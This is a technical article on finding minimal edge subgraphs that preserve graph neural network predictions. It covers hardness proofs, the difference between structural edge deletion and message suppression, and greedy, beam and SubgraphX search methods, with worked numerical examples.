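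For prime implicant explanations, trying one deletion at a time always works, even if the model violates the condition. The remaining edges must guarantee the prediction whichever deleted edges are put back, and keeping an extra edge can't weaken that guarantee. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses this for classifiers on tabular data. The procedure starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the others that remain still guarantee the prediction. In example B, the same procedure can drop b but neither a nor c, so it returns {a, c} whatever order it tries the deletions in.

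Each check is difficult because it covers many inputs. If an explanation contains six of 46 candidate edges, the other 40 can be added back in 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid listing these combinations by translating a model made of decision trees into logical constraints for a solver.

Their results show how often explanations without a guarantee can fail. In one example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and an explanation tool called Anchor gives four facts as sufficient: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad has all four properties, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The explanation with a guarantee has six facts. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations failed on at least one possible input. This test is harder than the one for graphs because it allows any combination of feature values,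 while the graph test only adds back the input's own edges.

### The search for the smallest subgraph

With $m$ candidate edges there are $2^m$ subgraphs, since each edge is either in or out. A search for the smallest one that preserves the prediction can start with the empty subgraph, then try all single edges, all pairs and so on, stopping at the first that works. This is practical if that subgraph has few edges and there are few candidates. With 46 candidates, the average Akkas found for Cora, there are about 1.6 million subgraphs of up to five edges. With 948, the average for the network of Facebook pages, there are about 6 trillion.

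A much faster method that always works probably doesn't exist. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network has a sufficient set of at most $k$ inputs when one replaces all the others with fixed values. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true:

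1. Take a formula with $n$ variables that is false when all of them are true. (If it's true in that case, the problem is already solved.)
2. Build a network that outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if all $n$ inputs are 1.
3. Give the network an input of all ones, so that it outputs "yes", and replace every input outside the explanation with 0.
4. A set of fewer than $n$ inputs now preserves "yes" exactly when making those variables true and the others false satisfies the formula.

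A fast way to find the smallest set would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known. The result also applies to graph neural networks. In the one-layer GIN used for the examples, a present edge gives the MLP a 1 and a deleted edge gives it a 0, so the MLP can be the network from the proof. Checking each candidate set is fast, but the number of candidates makes the problem hard.

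The construction also shows that subset-minimal subgraphs are hard to find in general. The full set of edges is the only preserving subgraph if no assignment satisfies the formula, but it isn't subset-minimal if some assignment does. A fast method for finding any subset-minimal subgraph would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

Bassan and colleagues state that even finding a sufficient set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard, for any $\epsilon > 0$. Their proof for fixed replacement values has a gap. It relies on the hardness of approximating the largest clique, a set of nodes that are all linked to each other, but the sufficient set in their construction consists of the nodes outside the clique, and a simple algorithm finds such a set with at most twice as many nodes as necessary.

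The result still follows from the satisfiability construction. We can add $N$ more inputs that the formula ignores and have the network's second condition require all $n + N$ inputs to be 1. The smallest sufficient set then has fewer than $n$ inputs if the formula is satisfiable, and $n + N$ if it isn't. With a large enough $N$, even a very rough approximation would distinguish the two cases.

These proofs rule out a fast method that finds the smallest subgraph for every model, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. However, they use networks designed to be difficult, so typical trained models may not be as hard to explain.

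The smallest preserving subgraph can be hard to find even when adding edges never breaks the prediction. Suppose each neighbour of the target node covers some items on a list, and the label holds when the neighbours still connected to it together cover the whole list. Finding the fewest edges that keep the label is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) similarly uses set cover to show that finding the fewest new edges that change a node's label is NP-hard. In that proof, the label depends on whether the node can reach every item. If edges are undirected, "reach" has to mean within two hops, because otherwise one new edge could lead to many items through a chain of other sets.

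### Monotone and submodular scores

Greedy algorithms, which make the best single change at each step, have guarantees for some kinds of score. Let $f(S)$ be the score of a set of edges $S$. It is monotone if adding an edge never lowers it:

$$f(S \cup \{e\}) \geq f(S).$$

It is submodular if the gain from an edge never grows as the set gets larger. For $A \subseteq B$ and an edge $e$ outside $B$,

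$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B).$$

The score in example A is monotone but not submodular, because adding q to the empty set gains nothing, while adding it to {p} gains 3. The score in example B is submodular, because adding a given edge always changes the score by the same amount, but it isn't monotone, because adding b lowers the score.

If a score is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty set, adding the edge that increases it most at each step reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of edges. A subgraph with 63% of the best score may still not preserve the predicted class.

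A different guarantee applies to the number of edges needed to reach a threshold. In the set cover example, the number of items covered is monotone and submodular. With a list of 100 items, repeatedly adding the neighbour that covers the most new items uses at most about 5.2 times the minimum number of edges.

*Explaining the Inferences on Large Graph Flexibly via Subgraph Search* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, Lehigh University) shows that a natural score for explanations has neither property. The paper studies belief propagation, an older method in which nodes exchange messages about their probable classes according to fixed rules. It searches for a small tree of nodes that gives the target nearly the same class probabilities as the full graph. The score is the negative of the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, in both directions, between the two sets of probabilities.

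Their counterexample has a target X with two neighbours, Y, which favours the first class, and Z, which favours the second. The distances in the table follow from the probabilities they give for the three nodes.

| Nodes kept | Class probabilities for X | Distance from full graph |
|---|---|---|
| X | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.14 |
| X, Z | (0.11, 0.89) | 0.28 |
| X, Y | (0.79, 0.21) | 1.00 |
| X, Y, Z | (0.32, 0.68) | 0 |

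Adding Z to X increases the distance, so the score isn't monotone. Adding Y to X alone increases the distance by about 0.87, but adding Y to X and Z together reduces it by 0.28. The gain from Y is greater when the set is larger, so the score isn't submodular either.

Chen and colleagues also call their problem NP-hard, but they support this only by comparing it with an exhaustive search over features. The satisfiability proof gives firmer support for claiming NP-hardness for neural networks.

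Their counterexample doesn't apply directly to neural networks, but its cause also occurs there, when two neighbours pull the target in opposite directions. In example B, suppose the score is the negative distance between a subgraph's total and the full graph's total of 1. The subgraph {a} matches the full graph exactly, and adding b raises the distance to 2, so the score isn't monotone. Adding b to the empty set increases the distance from 1 to 3, while adding b to {a, c} reduces it from 2 to 0, so the score isn't submodular either. Any explainer that tries to match the model's output on the full graph can therefore have a score that is neither monotone nor submodular, even with a one-layer GIN.

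*Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) uses a greedy search for changes that lower a predicted risk, and it presents the 63% guarantee as conditional on submodularity. In ATEX-CF (2026), Zhang and colleagues instead assume that edge influence is submodular and conclude that the minimal set of edits is unique.

A submodular score can have more than one minimal preserving subgraph. Suppose three edges each add 1 to the score and the label holds at 2 or more. Any two edges preserve the label but one alone doesn't, so there are three minimal sets. Zhang and colleagues allow for several sets by choosing the first in a fixed order. This makes the output consistent, but it doesn't make the chosen edges more important than the others.

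### More than one correct answer

Even the smallest preserving subgraph may not be unique. Target P has two, one for each chain of links, and they share no edges.

A prediction can have a very large number of minimal preserving subgraphs when many edges are interchangeable. Bassan and colleagues (2026) show this with a majority rule. Applied to edges, the rule could give a target with 21 equivalent links its label whenever at least 11 are present. Any 11 of these links then form a smallest preserving subgraph, which is also a prime implicant explanation, and there are 352,716 such subgraphs. With $n$ links, the number grows roughly as $2^n / \sqrt{n}$.

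If any 11 of the 21 links are enough to preserve the prediction, two explainers could return correct subgraphs that share only one link. A list of 11 links would also give the false impression that the other ten mattered less. "Any 11 of these 21" describes the model's behaviour better, but an explainer that returns a single subgraph can't express it.

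## What removing an edge does inside the network

All the tests so far run the model with some edges removed. In the five-paper example, removing an edge only drops one message from a sum. In many real networks, removing an edge can mean two different things, because the edge also affects the weight given to other messages.

Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as degrees, normalisation and attention. Message suppression keeps the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero, so the other messages keep their coefficients. A subgraph can preserve a prediction under one operation but not the other.

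### One subgraph, two answers

Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours, a, b and c, and gets a certain label when the average is above 1.5. If the messages are 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 and the node gets that label.

If we keep only the edge from a, structural deletion leaves the node with one neighbour, so the average is 3 and the label stays the same. Under suppression the node still has three neighbours, but two of them send zero, so the average is 1 and the label changes.

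| Edges kept | Average under structural deletion | Average under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2, label kept | 2, label kept |
| a, b | 3, label kept | 2, label kept |
| a, c | 1.5, label lost | 1, label lost |
| a | 3, label kept | 1, label lost |
| c | 0, label lost | 0, label lost |

The smallest preserving subgraph therefore has one edge under structural deletion and two under suppression. Structural deletion also makes the search harder, because adding an edge can destroy preservation. In this example, {a} keeps the label, {a, c} loses it, and the full graph keeps it. This can't happen under suppression in this example, because no message is negative. The prime implicant explanation is {a, b} under both operations.

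The operations also give different results for edge c. Suppressing its message changes nothing, because the message is already zero. Deleting the edge raises the average from 2 to 3, because the other two messages are no longer averaged with a zero.

### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give conditions under which the two operations always produce the same output. Their general layer has the same two steps as the one in the first section, with a coefficient added to each message:

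$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{c_{uv}(E, H)\, m_{uv} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big).$$

Here $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, which depends only on the two nodes' vectors, and $c_{uv}$ is the coefficient that scales it. The coefficient may depend on the set of edges $E$ and on all the nodes' current vectors $H$. The two conditions are:

- **Zero absorption:** adding zero messages never changes the aggregate.
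- **Edge-set freeness:** for given node vectors, removing edges never changes the coefficients of the remaining ones.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, every node has its original features under both operations.
2. Suppose all the node vectors agree after some layer. Each remaining edge then carries the same message in both runs.
3. Structural deletion aggregates these messages with recomputed coefficients, which edge-set freeness makes equal to the old ones.
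4. Suppression aggregates the same messages with the old coefficients, plus some zeros, which zero absorption makes harmless.
5. The vectors therefore agree after the next layer too, and so on to the last. Neither operation removes nodes, so a readout of the final vectors also gives the same result.

GIN meets both conditions because it takes a plain sum, with every coefficient equal to 1. The five-paper and two-chain examples use models of this kind, so their results hold under either operation.

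GCN fails edge-set freeness because its coefficients depend on degrees. In the five-paper network every paper has two neighbours, so a GCN would give every message a coefficient of 1/3. If only the link T–A remains, structural deletion raises the coefficients at T and A to 1/2, while suppression leaves them at 1/3. Without learned weights, two layers give T these numbers:

| Input | T's numbers | Probability of "neural networks" |
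|---|---|---|
| Full graph | (1.22, 0.78) | 0.61 |
| T–A, structural deletion | (2.00, 0.50) | 0.82 |
| T–A, suppression | (0.89, 0.22) | 0.66 |

The predicted class is the same in all three rows, but a test that allows the probability to change by at most 0.1 would accept T–A under suppression and reject it under structural deletion.

Attention networks fail the same condition, because a softmax makes the coefficients in each neighbourhood sum to one. In the first layer, deleting an edge with coefficient $\alpha$ divides the remaining coefficients in its neighbourhood by $1-\alpha$, so deleting an edge that had half the attention doubles the others. Suppression can also change attention in later layers, because it changes the node vectors, but the softmax still includes the suppressed edges.

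Di Mauro and colleagues tested GATv2, a newer attention network. Brody, Alon and Yahav introduced it in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021), after proving that an attention head in the original GAT ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. GATv2 lets the order depend on the receiving node, but it keeps the softmax, so it has the same problem with deletion.

Averaging fails zero absorption because zeros count in the denominator. If the average is instead written as a sum with coefficients of one over the number of neighbours, it fails edge-set freeness. Taking a maximum can be safe. Xu and colleagues describe a version of GraphSAGE that takes the maximum of non-negative messages, which extra zeros don't change.

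Di Mauro and colleagues measured how large the differences can be by trying every possible set of removed edges on a small graph with untrained models. The largest difference in a class's logit, its raw score before the softmax, was 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. It was zero for GIN and GraphSAGE with sum aggregation, but 0.410 for GraphSAGE with mean aggregation.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies every message by the number of neighbours and then averages fails both conditions, but it computes a plain sum, so the operations give the same result.

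For layers that take a weighted sum, the first-layer difference at node $v$ has an exact formula, where $U$ is the set of removed edges:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \to v \text{ kept}} \big(c_{uv}(E\setminus U, X) - c_{uv}(E, X)\big)\, m_{uv}.$$

The difference includes only the remaining messages. In the averaging example, a's coefficient rises from 1/3 to 1 and its message is 3, so the difference is (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2. A bigger change in coefficients doesn't always produce a bigger difference, because positive and negative messages can cancel.

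### What explainers and software do

The same explainer can mask edges differently in different implementations. Ying and colleagues define GNNExplainer's mask as a multiplier on the adjacency matrix, so a GCN that computes its degrees from the masked matrix also gets new coefficients. PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for graph neural networks, instead multiplies each finished message by the mask, so a mask value of zero suppresses the message (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*).

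The library's built-in fidelity function, in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, also runs the model with masks. Another function, in Debian's copy of *explanation.py*, extracts the explanation subgraph by filtering the edge list. Running a GCN on that subgraph is structural deletion, so it can give a different score from the fidelity function for the same edges.

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic et al., 2022) uses structural deletion to find counterfactual subgraphs. It recomputes node degrees after each change to the edges. It never deletes a node's connection to itself, so every node keeps its own vector from the previous layer.

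Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose a different operation because many edges may be needed only for normalisation. Their method, GraphMask, replaces an unneeded message with a learned vector instead of zero, and it makes this choice separately in each layer. In the averaging example, replacing the messages from b and c with 1 gives an average of 5/3, so a alone keeps the label. Replacing them with 0.5 gives 4/3, and the label is lost. Whether a alone is enough therefore depends on the replacement value and on whether b and c still count as neighbours in the average.

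Another option is to set node features to zero. The original tests of SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for connected subgraphs, did this to the nodes in the explanation and left their edges in place. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) blocked the messages on the explanation's edges instead. They measured fidelity as the fall in confidence after removal, and SubgraphX's fidelity was significantly lower with this method.

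SubgraphX scored higher on the original test, which zeroes node features, than on the test that blocks edges. Bajaj and colleagues correctly point out that nodes with zeroed features can still pass on messages from other nodes, but this would make the original test milder, so it doesn't explain the higher score. A likelier reason is that blocking edges leaves the nodes' own features in the graph, where the readout still counts them.

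Removing nodes can also matter. *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures how much accuracy a model loses on graphs without the explanation's edges. The loss is around 0.1 with "hard" removal, which reduces the number of nodes as well as edges, and around 0.01 with "soft" removal. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing nodes. Still, the guarantee for GIN no longer applies once nodes are removed, because a readout that sums over nodes then has fewer terms.

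### Testing explanations under both operations

An explainer uses one of these operations to select edges, and an evaluator may use another to score them. Di Mauro and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these two choices of operation.

Integrated gradients scores edges by giving each one a gate, opening all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adding up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. Placing the gates before the model computes degrees or attention gives a structural ranking of the edges, while placing them on the finished messages gives a suppression ranking.

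The evaluation removes the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of a ranking's edges and records how far the logit of the originally predicted class falls. The score is the area under this curve, a relative of fidelity+, so a higher score means that removing the chosen edges does more damage. Each ranking gets a score under both operations:

| | Scored by structural deletion | Scored by suppression |
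|---|---|---|
| Structural ranking | $F_{SS}$ | $F_{SM}$ |
| Suppression ranking | $F_{MS}$ | $F_{MM}$ |

Two differences compare the rankings under each evaluator, and their sum is the interaction:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M.$$

If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking scores higher than the other under its own operation. A positive $D$ is a weaker condition and does not guarantee this. For example, if $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$, then $D$ is 1, but the structural ranking scores higher under both operations.

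The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets: four synthetic, four of molecules and one of Reddit threads. Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They explained predictions for up to 50 test graphs per model.

The nine GIN combinations served as controls, since the operations should in theory give the same result. The largest average difference in the logit was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the models for Tox21, a molecular dataset, from the main comparison because these models were barely better than guessing. That left eight GCN combinations and three GATv2 combinations.

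The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11, and in nine of the 11 each ranking scored best under its own operation. The table shows six of the results, including the two where the rankings did not each score best under their own operation.

| Dataset and model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes (synthetic), GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Reddit threads, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
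| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist (synthetic), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic), GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

These differences can be large. The area for Reddit is 0.572. Since the curve covers removals from 0 to 50%, this means the structural ranking lowers the logit by about 1.14 more on average under structural deletion. In Synth-Dist, the suppression ranking scored higher under both operations. The BA-2Motifs result is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from −0.561 to 0.064 and the estimate changes from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

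The results also depend on which output the evaluator measures. When Di Mauro and colleagues used the predicted class's probability instead of its logit, the interaction disappeared on the synthetic dataset SPMotif and became positive on BA-2Motifs.

A ranking built with one operation tends to do well when the evaluator uses the same operation, so one explainer can come out ahead of another simply because its operation matches the evaluator's.

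Di Mauro and colleagues also checked GNNExplainer, which learns its mask by starting from a random one and adjusting it repeatedly. They first scored each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's version under both operations. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, five in favour of suppression and two of structural deletion. They then built a structural version, and each version scored best under its own operation in only four combinations.

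The count of four is hard to interpret because GNNExplainer's rankings were unstable. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. The main check used 100 steps, but in a separate trial the rankings hadn't settled after 1,600. The first comparison is more reliable because it scores the same ranking twice.

None of the experiment's tasks involves classifying nodes in a citation network. The experiment also removes the explanation's edges, while a test of a preserving subgraph removes all the others. That difference could matter a great deal for a GCN. Suppose a target and all its neighbours have 20 links each, so the message on each of the target's links has a coefficient of 1/21. Deleting one of those links raises the coefficients on the others by about 2.5%. Keeping one link and removing every other edge in the graph raises that link's coefficient to 1/2, more than ten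 times its original value. The choice of operation may therefore matter more for small preserving subgraphs than in this experiment, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Removing one direction or both

An explainer can score and remove the two directed edges of an undirected link separately, or it can treat them as a pair.

In the five-paper example, the full graph gives T the numbers (11, 7). Removing only A→T gives (2, 6), which changes the class to "genetic algorithms". Removing only T→A gives (10, 6), which doesn't change the class. Removing both gives (2, 6) again, because T→A affects the prediction only by sending T's own words to A and back over A→T. In node classification, the edge towards the target can therefore matter much more than the reverse edge. In graph classification, both directions can matter, since the readout uses the nodes at both ends.

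Removing the two directions of an undirected link separately shows which way the useful information flowed, but it can produce a graph that makes little sense as data. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected, so their version of Cora contains no one-way links for a GCN to train on. Lucic and colleagues avoid this problem by removing both directions together.

The choice also affects the reported size of an explanation. Six directed edges can represent anywhere from three links with both directions included to six links with only one direction each. Removing the top-ranked half of all directed edges could even cut one direction of every link without fully removing any link.

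For their main results, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked directed edges separately. When they added the scores for the two directions and removed both together, each ranking scored best under its own operation in all 11 combinations, up from nine. For BA-2Motifs, the interaction changed from −0.263 to 0.332, and the new interval was entirely above zero.

### Which operation fits which question

Structural deletion fits questions about the graph itself, such as whether the model would still predict "neural networks" if paper T had never cited paper A. Without that citation, both papers should have lower degrees. Structural deletion also fits the definition of a preserving subgraph, which is one that gives the same predicted class when the model is run on it alone. If a subgraph preserves the prediction only under suppression, reproducing the prediction also requires the coefficients from the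 full graph.

Suppression suits questions about what the model did with the original graph, such as whether it relied on the words that reached T from A. Deleting the link would remove those words but also change the weight of everything else, mixing the two effects. But suppression misses an edge's influence on the other messages, such as edge c's influence in the averaging example.

Both operations can produce out-of-distribution inputs. Structural deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules, and suppression can produce combinations of messages and coefficients that never occurred in training.

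Di Mauro and colleagues recommend stating the operation, the output measured, the target class and whether removal applies to one direction or both. If it's unclear from the question which operation to use, they recommend testing with both operations. In the averaging example, {a, b} passes both tests, while {a} passes only under structural deletion.

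## Deleting edges step by step

The most direct way to find a small preserving subgraph is to start with all candidate edges and delete them one at a time. At each step, greedy backward deletion tries deleting each remaining edge, then removes the one that affects the prediction least. The final subgraph passes the single-deletion test, but a smaller one may exist, and the search takes many runs of the model.

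### Greedy backward deletion

When more than one deletion would preserve the predicted class, the algorithm needs a score to choose between them, such as that class's probability or logit.

1. Start with a set $S$ that contains all $m$ candidate edges.
2. For every edge $e$ in $S$, run the model on $S \setminus \{e\}$.
3. Rule out the deletions that change the predicted class.
4. If any deletions remain, make the one that leaves the highest score and go back to step 2.
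5. If none remain, return $S$.

In the first round, greedy deletion measures how much the output changes when each edge is removed on its own, which He and Mishne call occlusion. It repeats the measurement in every round because deleting one edge can change the effect of deleting another. In example A, edges p and q add 3 to the score only when both are present. Deleting q therefore lowers the score by 3 at first, but has no effect once p has been deleted.

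The first round takes $m$ runs, the second takes $m-1$, and so on. In the worst case the algorithm continues until at most one edge is left, and the total is

$$m + (m-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

Testing every remaining edge in each round until none are left takes 20,100 runs for 200 edges, and 1,081 for the 46 edges that Akkas found in an average computation graph on Cora. For the 948 edges on the Facebook network, it takes 449,826 runs, which would last 75 minutes at a hundredth of a second per run. A computer can do the runs within a round in parallel, but it has to finish each round before starting the next. Learned deletion policies are designed to avoid most of these runs by predicting which edge to delete.

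Stopping early avoids few runs when the explanation is small. If the algorithm stops with $s$ edges, it avoids $s(s-1)/2$ runs. With 200 candidates and a final subgraph of five edges, it avoids ten runs.

### A wrong turn in the first round

Example A has five edges, and the label holds when the score is at least 3. Greedy deletion proceeds as follows:

| Round | Edges left | Score after each possible deletion | Edge deleted |
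|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, r, s, t | p: 4, q: 4, r: 3, s: 3, t: 3 | p |
| 2 | q, r, s, t | q: 4, r: 0, s: 0, t: 0 | q |
| 3 | r, s, t | r: 0, s: 0, t: 0 | none |

After 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 runs, the algorithm returns {r, s, t}, which has one edge more than the smallest answer, {p, q}. The mistake is in the first round. The algorithm compares only the immediate effects of single deletions, so it deletes p, which lowers the score by 3, rather than r, which lowers it by 4. Deleting r would have made s and t useless, and the algorithm could then have deleted both without lowering the score further.

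Greedy deletion can exceed the minimum by much more than one edge. If the second group had 100 edges instead of three, and still added 4 to the score only when complete, greedy deletion would return all 100 even though two are enough.

The algorithm can also stop too soon. In example C, deleting either edge alone changes the label, so the algorithm returns both edges after two runs, even though deleting both would have kept the label.

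The rule for choosing which edge to delete also affects the result. In example B, edges a, b and c contribute +1, −2 and +2, and the label needs a total above 0. Only b can be deleted first, and deleting it raises the total from 1 to 3. If the algorithm then keeps the total as high as possible, it deletes a and returns {c}. If it keeps the total as close as possible to the original 1, it deletes c and returns {a}. Both answers are smallest subgraphs.

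A faster version goes through the edges once, in a fixed order, and deletes each one if the predicted class stays the same without it. For 200 edges, this takes 200 runs of the network. Ignatiev and colleagues' procedure for tabular data has the same structure but uses a stricter test. If adding edges to a preserving subgraph never changes the prediction, the result is still subset-minimal, because an edge that is essential when many others are present stays essential when fewer are.

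The order then determines which subgraph the pass finds. In example A, the pass always deletes the first edge in the order, which breaks that edge's group, and then deletes the rest of the group. A random order starts with r, s or t in three cases out of five, and the pass then finds {p, q}. Two random passes take ten runs in total and find this smallest subgraph with a probability of 84%, while the greedy search takes twelve runs and misses it. Random orders do well here because the first deletion is more likely to hit the larger group, which may not be true for other models. Still, several passes in different orders are a sensible baseline for more elaborate searches because each pass takes few runs.

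### Deleting in batches

Deleting several edges per round saves time. *Interpretable Sparsification of Brain Graphs* (Li, Duda and colleagues, 2023) does this with graphs built from brain scans, in which every region is initially connected to every other. Each round scores the edges by importance and removes a fixed percentage with the lowest scores. The paper's best method improved accuracy by up to 5.1% with 55.0% fewer edges. But it retrained the model in every round, so the result is a better classifier rather than an explanation of an existing one.

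The same loop works with a fixed model. Each round can test the deletion of each remaining edge on its own, then remove the 10% of edges, rounded up, whose deletion affects the prediction least. For 200 edges, these tests take at most 200 / 0.1 = 2,000 runs in total, about a tenth of the number greedy deletion needs. One more run per round checks that the predicted class stays the same after the whole batch is removed.

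This check is necessary because deleting several edges together can change the prediction even when deleting any one of them alone does not, as with the links P–Q and P–R of target P. If a batch fails the check, the algorithm can restore its edges and try half as many.

Deleting edges in batches makes greedy deletion faster but doesn't correct its mistakes. In example A, a batch of two removes p and q together, and the search stops at {r, s, t} after 9 runs instead of 12.

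### Keeping several subgraphs at once

Beam search keeps the best $b$ subgraphs after each round instead of only one, so a deletion that looks slightly worse at first can still lead to the best final subgraph. It needs up to $b$ times as many model runs, or up to about 200,000 with 200 edges and a beam of ten.

A beam of two still fails on example A. The two best subgraphs after the first round are {q, r, s, t} and {p, r, s, t}, which both lead to {r, s, t}. A beam of three also keeps a subgraph that lacks one of r, s and t, such as {p, q, s, t}, and goes on to find {p, q}. It takes 28 runs if the algorithm doesn't reuse results for subgraphs it reaches twice. The beam has to be wide enough that near-copies of one subgraph don't fill it.

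On the same problem, an exhaustive search from the empty subgraph upwards would take at most 16 runs. *RACE* (2026) reports a similar result for the related task of explaining predictions on graphs with several types of link by deleting whole types. With up to ten types, exact search was the fastest method and guaranteed the best answer. With 20 types, only branch and bound improved on greedy and beam search. Branch and bound skips a group of candidates when it can show that none beats the best answer so far.

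*RACE* also compared a heuristic's number of deletions with the true minimum. The two matched in 102 of 120 cases, and the heuristic was off by one edge in the other five cases that had a solution. This is better than one might expect from example A. However, the task was to change a prediction, and finding the fewest edges that preserve one could be harder or easier.

Growing a subgraph from nothing can also take less computation. *GISExplainer* (2024) starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the edge that most increases the subgraph's importance, choosing among edges that touch those already included. *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (2019) uses beam search to grow subgraphs that explain belief propagation. It starts from the target alone and adds one node and one edge at a time without forming a cycle.

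Growing greedily to five edges out of 200 takes at most 990 runs, while deleting down to five takes 20,090. But in example A, every edge scores 0 on its own, so a growth search guided by that score must pick its first edge arbitrarily. Deletion starts with the other edges in place, so it immediately shows that all five contribute.

### SubgraphX: searching a tree of prunings

Beam search can't return to a subgraph once it has dropped it, but a tree search can, because it restarts from the full graph many times and uses the results of earlier attempts. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, built their explainer SubgraphX on Monte Carlo tree search. SubgraphX is still in use. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* runs it first and then considers only the edges it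 returns for deletion.

The root of the tree is the full graph, or the computation graph if the target is a node. Each branch removes one node together with all its edges. If the graph falls apart, only the largest connected piece stays. One pass of the search has these steps:

1. From the current subgraph, list up to 12 nodes to remove, and score the subgraph that each removal would leave.
2. Choose a removal $a$ by the rule below.
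3. Repeat until the subgraph is within a size limit that the user sets.
4. Add the final subgraph's score to the record of every removal on the path.

After 20 passes, SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring subgraph that it found within the size limit. The rule in step 2 picks the removal with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{k} C(a_k)}}{1 + C(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average final score of the paths that included this removal, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after it, and $C(a)$ counts how often the search has chosen it. The sum covers all removals available at that point, and $\lambda$ is 5 or 10 in the experiments. Other things being equal, the second term is larger for removals the search has rarely tried. With $\lambda = 10$, $R(a) = 0.5$ and nine earlier visits in total, the term is 15 for an untried removal and about 1.7 for one tried eight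 times.

The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total gain among players. Here the subgraph under consideration, $G_i$, is one player, and every other node within reach is a player of its own. With $P$ as the set of players and $f$ as the predicted probability, the value is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

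This is the average rise in probability when the subgraph joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. The formula has far too many terms to compute, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random groups of players. It sets absent nodes' features to zero.

Each of the 100 samples needs two runs of the model, so scoring the 12 options at a single step can take 2,400 runs. Greedy edge deletion needs at most 351 runs in total for a molecule with 26 bonds, about the average in BBBP, one of Yuan and colleagues' datasets. On 50 BBBP molecules, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.2 seconds for GNNExplainer. Computing the Shapley values without sampling took more than ten hours. SubgraphX's fidelity+ was higher, however, at 0.55 compared with GNNExplainer's 0.19.

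A subgraph with a high Shapley value is not necessarily a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Example A shows this if the raw score replaces the probability. Each edge there leads to its own neighbour, so removing neighbours amounts to removing edges. The pair {p, q} always adds 3 when it joins, so its value is 3, and {r, s, t} has a value of 4. The set {p, q, r} has a higher value than either, about 4.33 on average, because it always adds 3, and in the third of cases where s and t have already joined, r completes the other group and adds 4 more.

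With a limit of two neighbours, the highest-scoring subgraph is therefore {p, q}, which greedy deletion missed. With a limit of three, it is {p, q, r}, although r is unnecessary. SubgraphX doesn't check whether the subgraph keeps the predicted class or whether any edges can be dropped, so anyone who wants a minimal subgraph has to run both checks on its output.

### Why deleting nodes is different

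A search that removes nodes keeps every edge between the remaining nodes, so it can't select edges independently. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a triangle. If all three nodes stay, so do all three edges, and the search can't return just two of them. Node removal can produce only four of the triangle's seven connected subgraphs with at least one edge.

The difference grows in dense graphs, so it matters for social networks. If ten people are all friends with one another, keeping all ten means keeping 45 links, although nine would be enough to connect them. An explanation can therefore have the fewest possible nodes and still contain many unnecessary edges.

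SubgraphX also requires the explanation to be connected. This has little effect when explaining a node's label, but it can be restrictive when explaining a graph's label. Lu and colleagues give the example of a molecule with two separate nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms. A connected subgraph that includes both groups must also include part of the carbon ring between them.

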